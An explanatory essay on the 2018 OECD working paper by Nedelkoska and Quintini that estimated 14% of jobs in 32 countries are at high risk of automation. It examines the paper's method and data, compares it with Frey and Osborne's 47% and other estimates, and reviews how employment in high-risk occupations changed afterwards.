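# The 2018 OECD paper "Automation, skills use and training" by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini

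## What the paper measures and the estimates it set out to improve

*Automation, skills use and training* is a 124-page working paper by the economists Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, published it in March 2018 as No. 202 in its Social, Employment and Migration Working Papers series. Nedelkoska and Quintini estimate that 14% of jobs in 32 countries are at high risk of automation and a further 32% are at risk of significant change. *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), a summary for policymakers from IZA World of Labor, equates the 14% to more than 66 million workers.

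Quintini was a senior economist in the OECD's employment directorate. The Growth Lab, a research group at Harvard University, lists the paper among its fellows' working papers. Under the standard notice in the OECD series, a working paper should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. The opinions are the authors' own, and the results may be preliminary. It is therefore imprecise to cite the figures as the OECD's own, as people often do.

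### The survey behind the estimate

The data on jobs come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which is run by the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies and often called PIAAC. In each country, a sample of adults aged 16 to 65 take tests of literacy, numeracy and, in most countries, solving problems with a computer. Interviewers also question them at length about their education, pay and work. The useful part for a study of automation is the set of questions about tasks, in which workers report how often, from never to every day, they teach people, plan other people's activities, negotiate, work with their hands or face a problem that takes real thought.

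Two people with the same job title can answer these questions differently, so a researcher can estimate each surveyed worker's risk from the tasks that worker reports. This is a job-level estimate, whereas an occupation-based estimate gives everyone with the same title the same risk.

The survey answers that Nedelkoska and Quintini used date from 2012 and 2015, according to *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, the slides Quintini presented at a 2019 conference in Brussels. Their age matters because the tasks in a job change even when its title stays the same. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) compared two waves of the survey in high-income countries and found that AI exposure, a measure of how far work overlaps with what AI can do, had risen since the early 2010s, mainly because the tasks within occupations had shifted. The OECD's *How workers use their skills in the workplace*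 (2026) draws on a newer cycle of the survey, but the 14% estimate is based on the older answers.

### From 47% to 9%

PIAAC has no data on what machines can do, so Nedelkoska and Quintini drew on *The Future of Employment* (2013). In that paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford set out to estimate how many American jobs machine learning and mobile robots could automate. Most firms had yet to adopt the technology, so Frey and Osborne had no history to extrapolate from. They instead collected expert judgements on a few occupations and used a statistical model to extend them to the rest.

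They worked from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities each occupation involves. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read the task descriptions and labelled 70 occupations by hand, using 1 for automatable and 0 for not. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do every one of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

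Frey and Osborne then identified three "engineering bottlenecks", abilities that experts in 2013 judged hard to automate, and chose nine O\*NET variables to represent them.

| Engineering bottleneck | Why it looked hard in 2013 | O\*NET variables |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Robots struggled to identify objects in cluttered surroundings and to handle irregular ones | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces and awkward positions |
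| Creative intelligence | Programmers could not state what makes an idea valuable clearly enough to encode it | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Computers were poor at recognising human emotion in real time and worse at responding to it | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Most of the variables are ratings of the level of ability a job requires. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is at the low end, quickly packing oranges into crates is in the middle, and performing open-heart surgery is at the high end.

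Frey and Osborne trained a model on the 70 labelled occupations to predict the labels from the nine scores. They then used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the data set, which covered about 138 million American jobs in 2010. They divided the occupations into three bands, with cutoffs at 30% and 70%. Occupations above 70% accounted for 47% of US employment, those in the middle band for 19%, and those below 30% for the remaining third. Most jobs in transport and logistics, office support, and production were in the top band.

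The bottlenecks reflect the limits of technology when Frey and Osborne wrote. They cited the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which chat programs had so far failed to pass for human even in plain text, as evidence that social intelligence was beyond computers. Large language models have since made that example outdated.

Frey and Osborne acknowledged that the method behind their 47% estimate captured no variation within occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) focused on this limitation in their OECD study, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They argued that machines take over tasks, that most occupations combine tasks that are easy to automate with others that are hard to, and that people with the same job title do different mixes of tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks, for instance, a 98% probability of automation, but in an American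 survey only 24% of these clerks could do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92% and the share who could work this way was 4%.

I would not treat those examples as conclusive, because contact with people is a weak test of whether a job is safe from automation.

 

Frey and Osborne had already noted that cashiers and telemarketers deal with people all day without needing much social intelligence. But the figures do show that work varies within a single occupation, which an occupation-based estimate cannot account for.

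Arntz and colleagues built a job-level estimate by attaching Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American workers in PIAAC. They measured how those probabilities varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, and applied the resulting formula to 21 countries. They estimated that only 9% of American workers had a 70% or higher risk of automation. The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, and the national figures ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

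Much of the fall from 47% to 9% comes from how the estimated probabilities are distributed. Frey and Osborne's cluster at the two ends of the scale, while those of Arntz and colleagues are closer to the middle, where few jobs exceed the 70% cut-off for high risk. For example, if ten jobs each have a 60% risk, none counts as high risk. If six have a 95% risk and four have a 7.5% risk, the average is still 60%, but six of the ten count as high risk.

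In *Automation and the future of work*, a reply to both later studies, Osborne and Frey (2018) doubted that the work of truck drivers or cashiers varies enough from one worker to the next to explain so large a gap. They added that firms simplify tasks to suit a new machine, noting that farm labourers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries adopted the tractor.

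### What Nedelkoska and Quintini changed

Nedelkoska and Quintini kept the job-level approach. They claimed to improve on earlier international estimates by classifying occupations more finely and by using bottlenecks that match those from the experts' discussion.

The classification matters because researchers have to match Frey and Osborne's occupations to the workers in the survey. Arntz and colleagues had only two-digit codes from the international classification of occupations, which put taxi drivers, train drivers and crane operators in a single group. Each American worker therefore matched several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and Arntz and colleagues used a statistical procedure to find the most plausible one. Nedelkoska and Quintini used the Canadian sample, where four-digit codes separate taxi drivers from crane operators, so they could identify the labelled occupations much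 more directly.

The other change was to the variables in the formula. Besides tasks, Arntz and colleagues had included gender, education, income, sector and firm size. Osborne and Frey objected that this approach makes a female taxi driver with a doctorate appear safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The objection is strong if the aim is to measure what technology can do, because a machine's ability to drive a taxi doesn't depend on who drove it before. Nedelkoska and Quintini left out demographic variables and relied on tasks that correspond to the bottlenecks. Osborne and Frey credited them with avoiding the mistake, and suggested that this might be why their share of exposed jobs is higher than Arntz and colleagues' 9%.

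All three estimates still depend on the same 70 labels from Oxford. An error in the labels would affect all three, so agreement between any two would be weak evidence that either is right.

### What a risk of 70% means

Nedelkoska and Quintini define the risk of automation as the modelled probability that known technology could automate a job. They describe a probability above 70% as high risk and one between 50% and 70% as a risk of significant change. The 70% threshold follows Frey and Osborne, but the 50% threshold does not, so the 19% of jobs in Frey and Osborne's middle band is not comparable with the 32% in the OECD paper's middle band.

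The two OECD bands add up to 46% of jobs. This is close to Frey and Osborne's 47% but not comparable with it, because the 47% counts only jobs with a risk above 70%. The sum does show that many jobs are near the middle of the scale. Osborne and Frey noted that the median job in the OECD estimate has a risk of 48%.

The model relies on the Oxford labels, which separate fully automatable occupations from all others. Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, criticised these labels for not distinguishing among the occupations that are not fully automatable. A job with a 60% risk might therefore be one where a machine could do most of the work, or one that is hard to classify because its mix of tasks resembles both kinds of labelled occupation. Nedelkoska and Quintini come close to reading risk as the share of tasks that machines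 could do when they take the 50–70% band to mean that many tasks, though not all, are automatable. That interpretation is plausible, but the model's estimates don't establish it.

If the probabilities are exactly right, technology could take over about 70 of every 100 jobs with a 70% risk. How many jobs would disappear depends on factors the model leaves out.

The most obvious obstacle to automation is cost. A firm buys a machine when it is cheaper than the worker, but Frey and Osborne made no allowance for future wages or the price of equipment. Law can also hold a technology back. Driverless cars needed new legislation state by state, and they raise the question of who is liable after a crash. Firms can also be slow to adopt machines that are legal and cheap. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of German firms in which only 18% knew of "Industrie 4.0", the government's project for digitalising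 industry, and 4% had started such a project or were about to.

Workers also adjust by moving to tasks that machines don't do or that they create. New technology can also add jobs elsewhere, because someone has to produce it and because lower prices raise demand. One study that Arntz and colleagues cite estimated that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. The next wave of technology may not have the same effect, but the estimate shows that total employment can rise even as more jobs become open to automation.

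The risk estimates also have no time frame. Frey and Osborne confused this point when they wrote of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" and suggested treating the probability scale as a rough timeline. In 2018 they insisted that they had said nothing in their study about the pace of automation. The method supports this later position, since neither the labels nor the nine variables measure time.

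Public accounts of the figures left out much of this. One heading in the OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) reads "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation", which presents a share of automatable jobs as a possible loss of jobs. Robotics and Automation News (2018) dropped even the "may" in its headline, *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs*. The OECD was more careful in a report on digitalisation that cites the paper, where it said it was unclear how far the likelihood of automation would turn into actual automation.

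## How the risk is estimated for a single job

Nedelkoska and Quintini calculate each worker's risk with a formula that turns ten survey answers about tasks into a probability. To build it, they needed answers from people in occupations that the Oxford experts had already labelled, so they started with occupational codes.

### Finding the labelled occupations in Canada

The labels were given to American job titles, but PIAAC records jobs in ISCO-08, the international classification, which has 436 groups at its most detailed, four-digit level. Temizel (2020), who reconstructed the OECD method step by step in the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Who is at risk of automation?*, reports that Nedelkoska and Quintini matched the 70 occupations by hand to 79 ISCO groups. The numbers differ because the two systems divide work differently. For example, the single ISCO group "Car, taxi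 and van drivers" covers two of the labelled American occupations. Other American titles correspond to several ISCO groups, which then all get the same label.

Some of the matches look wrong. Nedelkoska and Quintini paired compliance officers with process control technicians, whereas the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' conversion table pairs them with customs inspectors and with officials who handle licences and benefits. Seven labelled occupations had no match, including dishwashers, paralegals and claims adjusters. Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019) lists all 70 labels and shows that all seven were labelled 1, for automatable. Losing them may have lowered the estimates a little, by an amount that depends on how many Canadians do those jobs.

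Nedelkoska and Quintini used data on Canadian workers to fit the formula because Canada had by far the largest sample, with more than 26,000 respondents, compared with almost 9,500 in Poland, the next largest. Sample size matters because the method depends on how tasks vary among people in the same occupation. By Temizel's count, 4,656 Canadians worked in the labelled occupations, or about 59 per ISCO group.

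The drawback is that the method applies the Canadian relationship between tasks and labels to all 32 countries. A Slovak worker's risk depends on that worker's own answers and on Canadian weights. Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, objects that a single country may have an unusual mix of industries, place in global supply chains or set of labour institutions. The weights matter a good deal for comparisons between countries. In Quintini's slides, differences in tasks within industries account for about 70% of the gap in risk between Canada and other countries, and differences in the mix of industries account for 30%.

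### Ten questions for three bottlenecks

Nedelkoska and Quintini chose ten PIAAC questions to represent Frey and Osborne's nine variables. For each question, workers rated on a five-point scale how often they do a particular activity.

| Engineering bottleneck | What the PIAAC questions cover | What has no equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Using skill or accuracy with hands or fingers | Cramped work spaces |
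| Creative intelligence | Solving simple problems (5 minutes at most); solving complex problems (at least 30 minutes' thought) | Fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Teaching; advising; planning other people's activities; sharing information with co-workers; negotiating; persuading or influencing; selling | Assisting and caring for others |

These questions measure how often workers do a task, while most of Frey and Osborne's variables measure how much ability a job requires. A surgeon and a fruit packer can both truthfully say that they use their hands with skill every day, and the formula treats their answers the same.

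The lack of a question about care is probably the more serious problem. A care assistant who washes and reassures patients all day, but rarely negotiates or plans for others, reports few of the tasks that lower the risk. The formula will therefore tend to rate this job as easier to automate than the experts' reasoning would suggest. In her slide on the bottlenecks, Quintini warns of a "potential over-estimate at low end", which is the error one would expect for low-paid care work.

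### From answers to a probability

The formula is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is the label of the worker's occupation, and the predictors x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten answers:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀x₁₀

risk of automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The regression finds the coefficients β that make the predicted probabilities fit the Canadian workers' labels as closely as possible. A negative coefficient means that people who do the task more often tend to be in occupations labelled 0. The sum z is the log-odds, which can take any value, and the second line converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Log-odds of 0 give a risk of 50%, and log-odds of about 0.85 give 70%, the threshold for high risk.

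Suppose two office clerks share a job title and give the same answers to eight of ten questions, differing only on planning other people's activities and influencing people. The numbers here are illustrative, not the paper's own coefficients. The first clerk has log-odds of 1.0, which gives a risk of 73%. The second is two steps higher on both scales. If each step lowers the log-odds by 0.2 for planning and 0.1 for influencing, the second clerk's log-odds are 0.4, which gives a risk of 60%. Only the first job counts as high risk. The direction of the effect is realistic, since Temizel found that planning for others and influencing were among the skills that lowered the risk most.

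Nedelkoska and Quintini applied the Canadian coefficients in this way to every worker in the 32 countries and counted how many had an estimated risk above each threshold. Lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% raises the share of jobs above it from 14% to 46%. When Coelli and Borland made the same change to Frey and Osborne's estimates, the share rose only from 48% to 64%, because fewer of those jobs are near the middle of the risk scale.

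Another weakness is that the coefficients come from differences between occupations, but Nedelkoska and Quintini use them to distinguish workers within the same occupation. Everyone in a labelled occupation has the same label, so the data contain no direct evidence that a cashier who plans more is harder to replace than other cashiers. It still seems a reasonable guess, since a machine that can't plan in an office probably can't plan in a shop either. But no expert has judged the individual jobs, so nobody has checked it.

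Another difficulty is that the formula adds up the answers. If a bottleneck prevents automation, one should be enough to protect a job, as Coelli and Borland point out about Frey and Osborne's model. But the formula can still give a high risk to a worker whose job depends entirely on one hard-to-automate ability, because the other nine answers are low.

The ten answers are also only moderately good at predicting the labels. Temizel gives the Canadian model a score of 0.74, which is the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen worker labelled 1 than to one labelled 0. A coin toss would score 0.5, and Frey and Osborne's preferred model scored about 0.89 on their labelled occupations. A model with weak predictors gives most people a probability fairly close to the average, so few of them exceed 70%. Some of the fall from 47% to 14% may therefore be due to weak predictors rather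 than safe jobs.

### Why the estimate is 14% and not 9%

Part of the difference from Arntz and colleagues' 9% may come from the countries covered rather than the method, since their average covers 21 countries and Nedelkoska and Quintini's covers 32. For the United States, which is in both papers, Temizel quotes an OECD figure of 10%, only one point higher than Arntz and colleagues' figure.

Besides using different occupational codes and personal characteristics, the two studies started from different data. Nedelkoska and Quintini went back to the 70 yes-or-no labels, whereas Arntz and colleagues used the probabilities that Frey and Osborne had estimated for all occupations. *Automation and Job Transformation in Canada*, a Statistics Canada study by Frenette and Frank (2020), reports that when Arntz and colleagues attached those probabilities to American workers in PIAAC, 38% were at high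 risk. The share fell to 9% once Arntz and colleagues replaced each worker's probability with the one their regression predicted.

Coelli and Borland attribute the drop from 38% to 9% mainly to the data, and doubt that it reflects different tasks within occupations. The data sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and covered a limited set of tasks, so it could not capture the differences between occupations. Nedelkoska and Quintini's four-digit occupation codes address the broad grouping, but their data still covers a limited set of tasks.

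The type of regression matters too. Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) tested this in Austria with new labels in *The future of employment revisited*. Between December 2017 and January 2018, they asked 35 people whether technology would replace the characteristic tasks of the country's most common occupations "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". Of the 35, 21 were machine-learning experts and academics, and the rest came from companies. They fitted their models to German workers in PIAAC, whose data had four-digit occupation codes, and applied the results to 2,051 Austrians.

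A logistic model, which used only the 45 occupations where at least 75% of the experts agreed, put 45% of Austrian workers at high risk. A fractional model, the type Arntz and colleagues used, included the share of experts who said yes for each occupation and put 12% at high risk. When Lorenz and colleagues gave everyone in an occupation the same typical tasks, the fractional estimate rose to 20%. In this experiment, ignoring differences between workers added 8 percentage points, while switching from the fractional to the logistic model added 33.

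The comparison is imperfect because the logistic model also dropped the occupations on which the experts disagreed. Requiring only 50% agreement lowered the logistic estimate to 24%, and requiring 90% raised it to 57%. Frey and Osborne labelled only occupations they were confident about, which probably raised their estimate in the same way.

In *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021), an earlier version of the study, Stephany and Lorenz attributed the spread between published estimates largely to the choice of model, not to workers' tasks, and thought the logistic model fitted better. By 2023, Lorenz and colleagues attributed the spread to both model choice and tasks, and preferred the fractional model, whose predictions correlated better with data held back from the fitting. The later position is easier to defend because tasks did make a difference of 8 points.

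Nedelkoska and Quintini also used a logistic model but arrived at 14%, probably because their predictors were weaker. The Austrian models used about 40 tasks along with details of the worker, job and firm. Stephany and Lorenz report a score of 0.94 for their logistic model, though they measured this on the same data they used to fit the model. A model that separates the labels that well puts many workers near 0 or 100%. Nedelkoska and Quintini's model used ten questions and scored 0.74, so it puts far fewer workers at the extremes.

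The ranking of occupations seems more robust than the share at high risk. In the Austrian study, the broad occupational groups ranked in the same order under both models, with clerical workers at the top.

### How far other studies support the figure

Temizel made the closest check of the original estimate, which outsiders can't simply rerun because Canada's public data file omits detailed occupational codes for privacy reasons. Temizel replaced the hand-made match with the official conversion table, added questions on giving presentations and cooperating with co-workers, and compared the 24 countries whose codes were available. The best combination was Britain, New Zealand and Poland, with 2,818 workers in labelled occupations and a score of 0.80. When Temizel applied the new formula to 33 countries, about 14% of workers were again rated at high risk.

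This is good evidence that the total does not depend on Canada or on the odd matches, but weaker evidence that one formula suits every country. When Temizel fitted the model to all the available countries together, the score fell to 0.66, even though the number of labelled workers rose to 17,735. This may be because the same tasks go with different labels in different countries, or because people interpret the questions differently.

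Pouliakas also put the share at high risk at 14%, using a 2014 survey of about 49,000 employees in the 28 countries then in the EU. The survey asked how important various skills were in a job and how often the work involved routine, autonomous or learning tasks. Pouliakas found 3,471 workers in 68 of the 70 labelled occupations by searching job descriptions for keywords, then fitted a logistic model to all countries at once. The match with the OECD figure is partly luck, because Pouliakas had combined several related skills into summary scores. When those skills entered the model separately, the share at high risk rose to about 20%.

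Frenette and Frank followed the approach of Arntz and colleagues but used only tasks as predictors, not personal or firm characteristics. In a 2016 sample of 2,267 paid workers in Canada, they found that 10.6% were at high risk and a further 29.1% had a risk between 50% and 70%. The earlier estimate of the high-risk share in Canada was 9%. Osborne and Frey had suggested that leaving out personal characteristics might explain why the OECD estimate is higher. The Canadian result suggests that leaving them out has a small effect, although the survey and occupational codes also changed.

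| Study | Workers covered | Source of the expert judgements | Model | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues | 21 countries | Oxford, through Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Fractional | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 32 countries | Oxford labels | Logistic | 14% |
| Temizel | 33 countries | Oxford labels | Logistic | 14% |
| Pouliakas | 28 EU countries | Oxford labels | Logistic | 14% |
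| Frenette and Frank | Canada | Oxford, through Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Fractional | 10.6% |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Austria | 35 experts in Austria | Logistic | 45% |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Austria | 35 experts in Austria | Fractional | 12% |

The three estimates of 14% all use the Oxford labels and the same type of model, so their agreement shows little more than that the method gives similar results with different workers and questions. Only the Austrian study uses its own labels, and these cover significant change within ten years rather than full automation. Its 12% estimate matches the figure Arntz and colleagues gave for Austria, but this isn't strong support either, because both come from fractional models, which tend to produce small high-risk groups.

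The estimates therefore depend heavily on 70 judgements made in 2013. Coelli and Borland note that Frey and Osborne never explained how they combined the experts' opinions, and that the experts seem to have had little information about each job. Their main example is accountants and auditors, whom the experts labelled fully automatable even though the official task list for that occupation includes interviewing staff, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to how a business operates. The experts were also asked to assume that big data was available, but gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs, including 12 of the 13 professional and technical occupations they labelled automatable.

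Coelli and Borland wrote in 2019 that interpreting information was usually thought to be beyond AI, which is no longer a safe assumption. But their criticism of the process still holds, and a hasty 0 (not automatable) would do as much damage as a hasty 1 (automatable). The experts gave economists, lawyers and fashion designers a 0, and a panel today might disagree. In 2022, the OECD surveyed experts for new judgements.

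Coelli and Borland also found that the labels don't fit the theory behind them. Frey and Osborne had named finger and manual dexterity as bottlenecks, but occupations that need more of either were no less likely to be labelled 1. The OECD formula is based on the same labels, so skilled manual workers' dexterity may do little to lower their estimated risk.

Finally, they compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew more slowly in occupations with a higher probability, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for whether the work was routine or manual. Five years is a short period for testing estimates that don't specify a date. Still, the result gives little reason to think the labels captured something about new technology that older measures of routine work had missed.

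## Which jobs and countries are at high risk, and what happened to those jobs

Most jobs in the OECD estimates are well away from both ends of the risk scale. About 14% are at high risk, 32% are at risk of significant change, and 26% are at low risk, which MIT's *OECD estimates 14% of jobs at high risk of automation* (2023) gives as below 30%. The remaining 28%, which summaries rarely mention, have a risk between 30% and 50%. The median risk of 48% is just below the band for significant change, so a slightly different formula could move many jobs across its boundary.

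The 66 million workers in the IZA summary are the 14% whose jobs are at high risk. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* put 210 million jobs at risk by adding the 32% whose work Nedelkoska and Quintini expected to change. The two figures are consistent, since both imply total employment of roughly 460 or 470 million. But 210 million is a poor guide to how many jobs machines could take over, because about two-thirds of those jobs are in the 32%.

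The OECD's figure for the middle band also differs slightly between documents. It is 32% in the working paper and 34% in the *Skills Summit 2018 Issues Paper* from June 2018. Both give 14% for the high-risk band.

### Why countries differ

According to Shen's *Jobs in these countries are safest from a robot revolution*, the share of jobs at high risk is about 6% in Norway, 7% in Finland, 8% in Sweden and 10% in the United States. The high end includes Greece at 23%, Slovenia at 25% and Slovakia at 33%. Jobs in English-speaking and Nordic countries and the Netherlands are generally harder to automate than jobs in Eastern and Southern Europe, Germany, Chile and Japan.

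A later OECD policy brief, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), puts the share of jobs at high risk at 6.5% in Norway and 34.6% in Slovakia. These small differences from the 2018 paper's figures matter little at the extremes, but in the middle of the table a point or two can change a country's rank. Nedelkoska and Quintini warned that rankings near the average were uncertain, so it would be unwise to conclude that a country at 13% is better placed than one at 15%.

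To find out why countries differ, Nedelkoska and Quintini used a shift-share analysis, which splits the gap between two countries into two parts. Let sᵢ be the share of a country's workers in industry i and rᵢ their average risk, and let a superscript C mark the same quantities for Canada, the comparison country. One common way to write the split is:

R − Rᶜ = Σ (sᵢ − sᵢᶜ) rᵢᶜ + Σ sᵢ (rᵢ − rᵢᶜ)

The first sum is the part of the gap due to different mixes of industries. The second is the part due to differences in risk within the same industry, which in this method means that workers in the two countries report different tasks. In the gap with Canada mentioned earlier, the first accounts for 30% and the second for 70%.

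A country's mix of industries and the risk within each industry can push its average risk in opposite directions, as in South Korea. The Economist notes that manufacturing has 30% of jobs there and 22% in Canada, yet Korean jobs are on average harder to automate. As a hypothetical example, if the average risk were 60% in manufacturing and 40% elsewhere in Canada, and 50% and 38% in Korea, the overall average would be 44.4% in Canada and 41.6% in Korea. Compared with Canada, Korea's larger manufacturing sector would add 1.6 points to its average, but the lower risk within each industry would subtract 4.4.

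One explanation for Korea's low figure is that Korean employers combine routine tasks with social and creative ones in the same job. If so, other countries could lower their risk by reorganising work. Another is that Korean firms had already automated the easiest jobs before the survey, leaving only the harder ones, in which case the low figure partly reflects past automation. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

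The 70% also overstates how much depends on the way employers design a given job, because it includes differences in the mix of occupations within an industry. A car industry with many engineers and few assemblers will look safer than one with the opposite mix, even if engineers and assemblers do the same work in both countries. When Quintini repeated the analysis with occupations in place of industries, differences within and between occupations were equally important. Half of the gap between countries therefore remains when comparing people in the same occupation, though some of that half may come from how people in different countries answer questions about their work.

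### Occupations and industries

The 2021 brief also gives the share of jobs at high risk in 38 occupational groups, which ranges from 1.1% for chief executives, senior officials and legislators to 50.1% for food preparation assistants. Skilled forestry and fishery workers, assemblers and machine operators have the next highest shares, while managers, teachers and health professionals are near the bottom. The average across the groups is 18%, higher than the 2018 paper's overall figure of 14%, probably because each group counts equally regardless of how many people work in it.

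General and keyboard clerks have only just above the average risk, whereas Frey and Osborne put most office support jobs in their highest-risk band and clerical workers ranked first for risk in the Austrian study. Personal care workers are slightly below the average. The survey had no question about care, which may have raised their estimated risk but did not put them among the riskiest groups.

The risk of automation is highest in manufacturing and agriculture. It is also high in some service industries, including postal and courier services, land transport and food services.

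### Whether jobs change or disappear

The OECD's public message was that many more jobs would change than disappear. Nedelkoska and Quintini had some historical evidence on this, because they also used national data from Germany and the United Kingdom. The tasks that a country's workers do can change because people in an occupation start doing different things, or because employment moves towards occupations with different tasks.

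Britain and Germany both moved away from manual tasks as employment shifted out of the most manual occupations. Analytical tasks became more important in both countries, through changes within occupations and shifts in employment between them. Social tasks also became more important, through changes within occupations in Britain and through both kinds of change in Germany.

This supports the OECD's message for social and analytical work, where existing jobs took on new content, but counts against it for manual work. Manual work declined because manual occupations shrank relative to others, and a worker in a shrinking occupation may well experience that as a lost job. Quintini reports the direction of these changes but not their size, so they can't show which kind of change was more common. They are also limited evidence about the cause, since trade and rising education could have moved employment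 in the same direction.

Quintini's data on regions show a similar shift between 2011 and 2016. Employment grew in 60% of regions, mostly in less risky occupations, and fell in another 22%, mostly in riskier ones. Only 10% of regions gained jobs mainly in riskier occupations, and 9% lost jobs mainly in less risky ones.

### Employment from 2012 to 2019

The OECD later tested the estimates itself. In the working paper behind the policy brief, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) compared the risk of automation in 2012 with how employment had changed in 21 countries by 2019, using the same 38 occupational groups. Because the survey came before the changes in employment, this was a fair test of whether the estimates could predict them.

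Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. The largest increase was 51.3%, for information and communications technology professionals, who are in the safer half. Without them, the average for that half would still be about 16%. Employment fell in only a few groups, including metal and machinery workers, handicraft and printing workers, and a residual group of clerical workers, which shrank by 13.5%.

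These averages give each occupation equal weight. Weighting occupations by size instead lowers the figure for employment growth across all 21 countries from 12% to 8.4%, and changes Finland's 2% fall to a 3.3% rise.

The OECD concluded that its risk estimates had predicted employment growth by occupation well. That is fair when comparing the higher-risk and lower-risk halves of occupations, but it overstates their accuracy for individual occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk and the second-fastest growth. Assemblers, with the third-highest risk, also grew faster than average. Sales workers declined, and the brief lists them among the high-risk occupations, but its chart puts them slightly below the average risk.

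Across countries, Georgieff and Milanez found no sign that a higher risk of automation led to slower employment growth. This held after they controlled for national wealth, taxes, product market regulation and labour market institutions, and the recovery from the financial crisis didn't explain it either. Employment also grew no more slowly in countries that added more industrial robots. The OECD's online abstract of the brief reports higher employment growth in the higher-risk countries, but the brief itself reports only that growth was no lower.

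The OECD's suggested explanation is that automation raises productivity, which lowers prices and increases demand, so firms hire more people. Productivity did grow faster in the countries with a higher average risk. But several of these were in Eastern Europe, where productivity had more room to catch up with richer countries, so the same pattern could have appeared without automation. Twenty-one countries are also too few to rule out a modest positive or negative effect on employment.

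Job stability fell more in occupations at higher risk of automation. For every additional 10 percentage points of risk, job tenure fell by the equivalent of about one month over seven years, after adjustment for workforce ageing. The effect was stronger for older workers. The change is small and would not show up in figures for job growth.

In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 53% of workers with a middle level of education and 13% of the highly educated. The employment rate of people with little education still kept pace with that of other groups, mainly because their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points, roughly in line with the demand for their work. But the share of these workers in the six riskiest occupations rose by 5.9%.

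None of this shows that automation caused the slower growth. Marrison, summarising the paper for the American non-profit SSTI, writes that automation worsened the prospects of skilled agricultural workers, clerical support workers, and metal and machinery workers. The comparison of the two halves can't support that claim, because it doesn't record which employers bought machines or what happened to their staff. Many of the same manufacturing jobs also face competition from imports. The OECD (2026) estimates in its latest *Employment Outlook* that in the 2000s manufacturing job losses, as a share of the working-age population, were up to 5.5 percentage points higher in the German districts most exposed to competition from low-wage countries than in the least exposed. The fall in the number of people with little education could also have slowed hiring in low-skilled occupations, because fewer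 people were available for those jobs.

The OECD estimates may also reflect a decline in routine work that was already under way, as Coelli and Borland's test of Frey and Osborne's probabilities suggests. This matters a good deal for predicting what a new technology will do, though perhaps not for identifying which broad groups of occupations are likely to grow slowly.

Total employment can also grow without the people who lost jobs finding new ones. Electron Libre's *According to the OECD, AI does not destroy jobs*, citing the 2026 *Outlook*, reports that total employment kept rising in the regions most exposed to digital technologies, especially in tasks that machines don't do. But the OECD notes that when a region recovers from a shock, the new jobs are typically in different activities and go to people who recently entered the local labour market.

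### The OECD's newer measures

In 2022 the OECD replaced the nine-year-old Oxford labels with a new survey of experts. Lassébie and Quintini (2022), in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, asked specialists from several fields of AI how far technology could automate each of about 100 skills and abilities. They then used O\*NET to link the answers to the occupations that require those skills.

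This addresses Coelli and Borland's criticism that the Oxford experts seem to have known little about the jobs they labelled. The new experts had to judge only what technology can do, and the information about jobs came from O\*NET. The drawback is that the measure is once again based on occupations.

The OECD quotes a figure of about 27% from this work. *Using AI in the workplace*, an OECD policy paper, describes it as the share of employment in the occupations at highest risk once AI is taken into account. The 27% counts everyone in those occupations, including people whose own tasks would be hard to automate, while the 14% counts individual jobs, so the two figures don't show that the risk has nearly doubled. Better technology may explain some of the difference, but it is impossible to tell how much because the experts, the questions, the job data and the definition of high risk all changed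 at once.

*What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* finds that only 18% to 27% of the skills and abilities required in the riskiest occupations are highly automatable, so the 27% of employment in these occupations doesn't mean that machines could do all the work in them. The two 27% figures match by coincidence, since one is a share of employment and the other is a share of skills and abilities.

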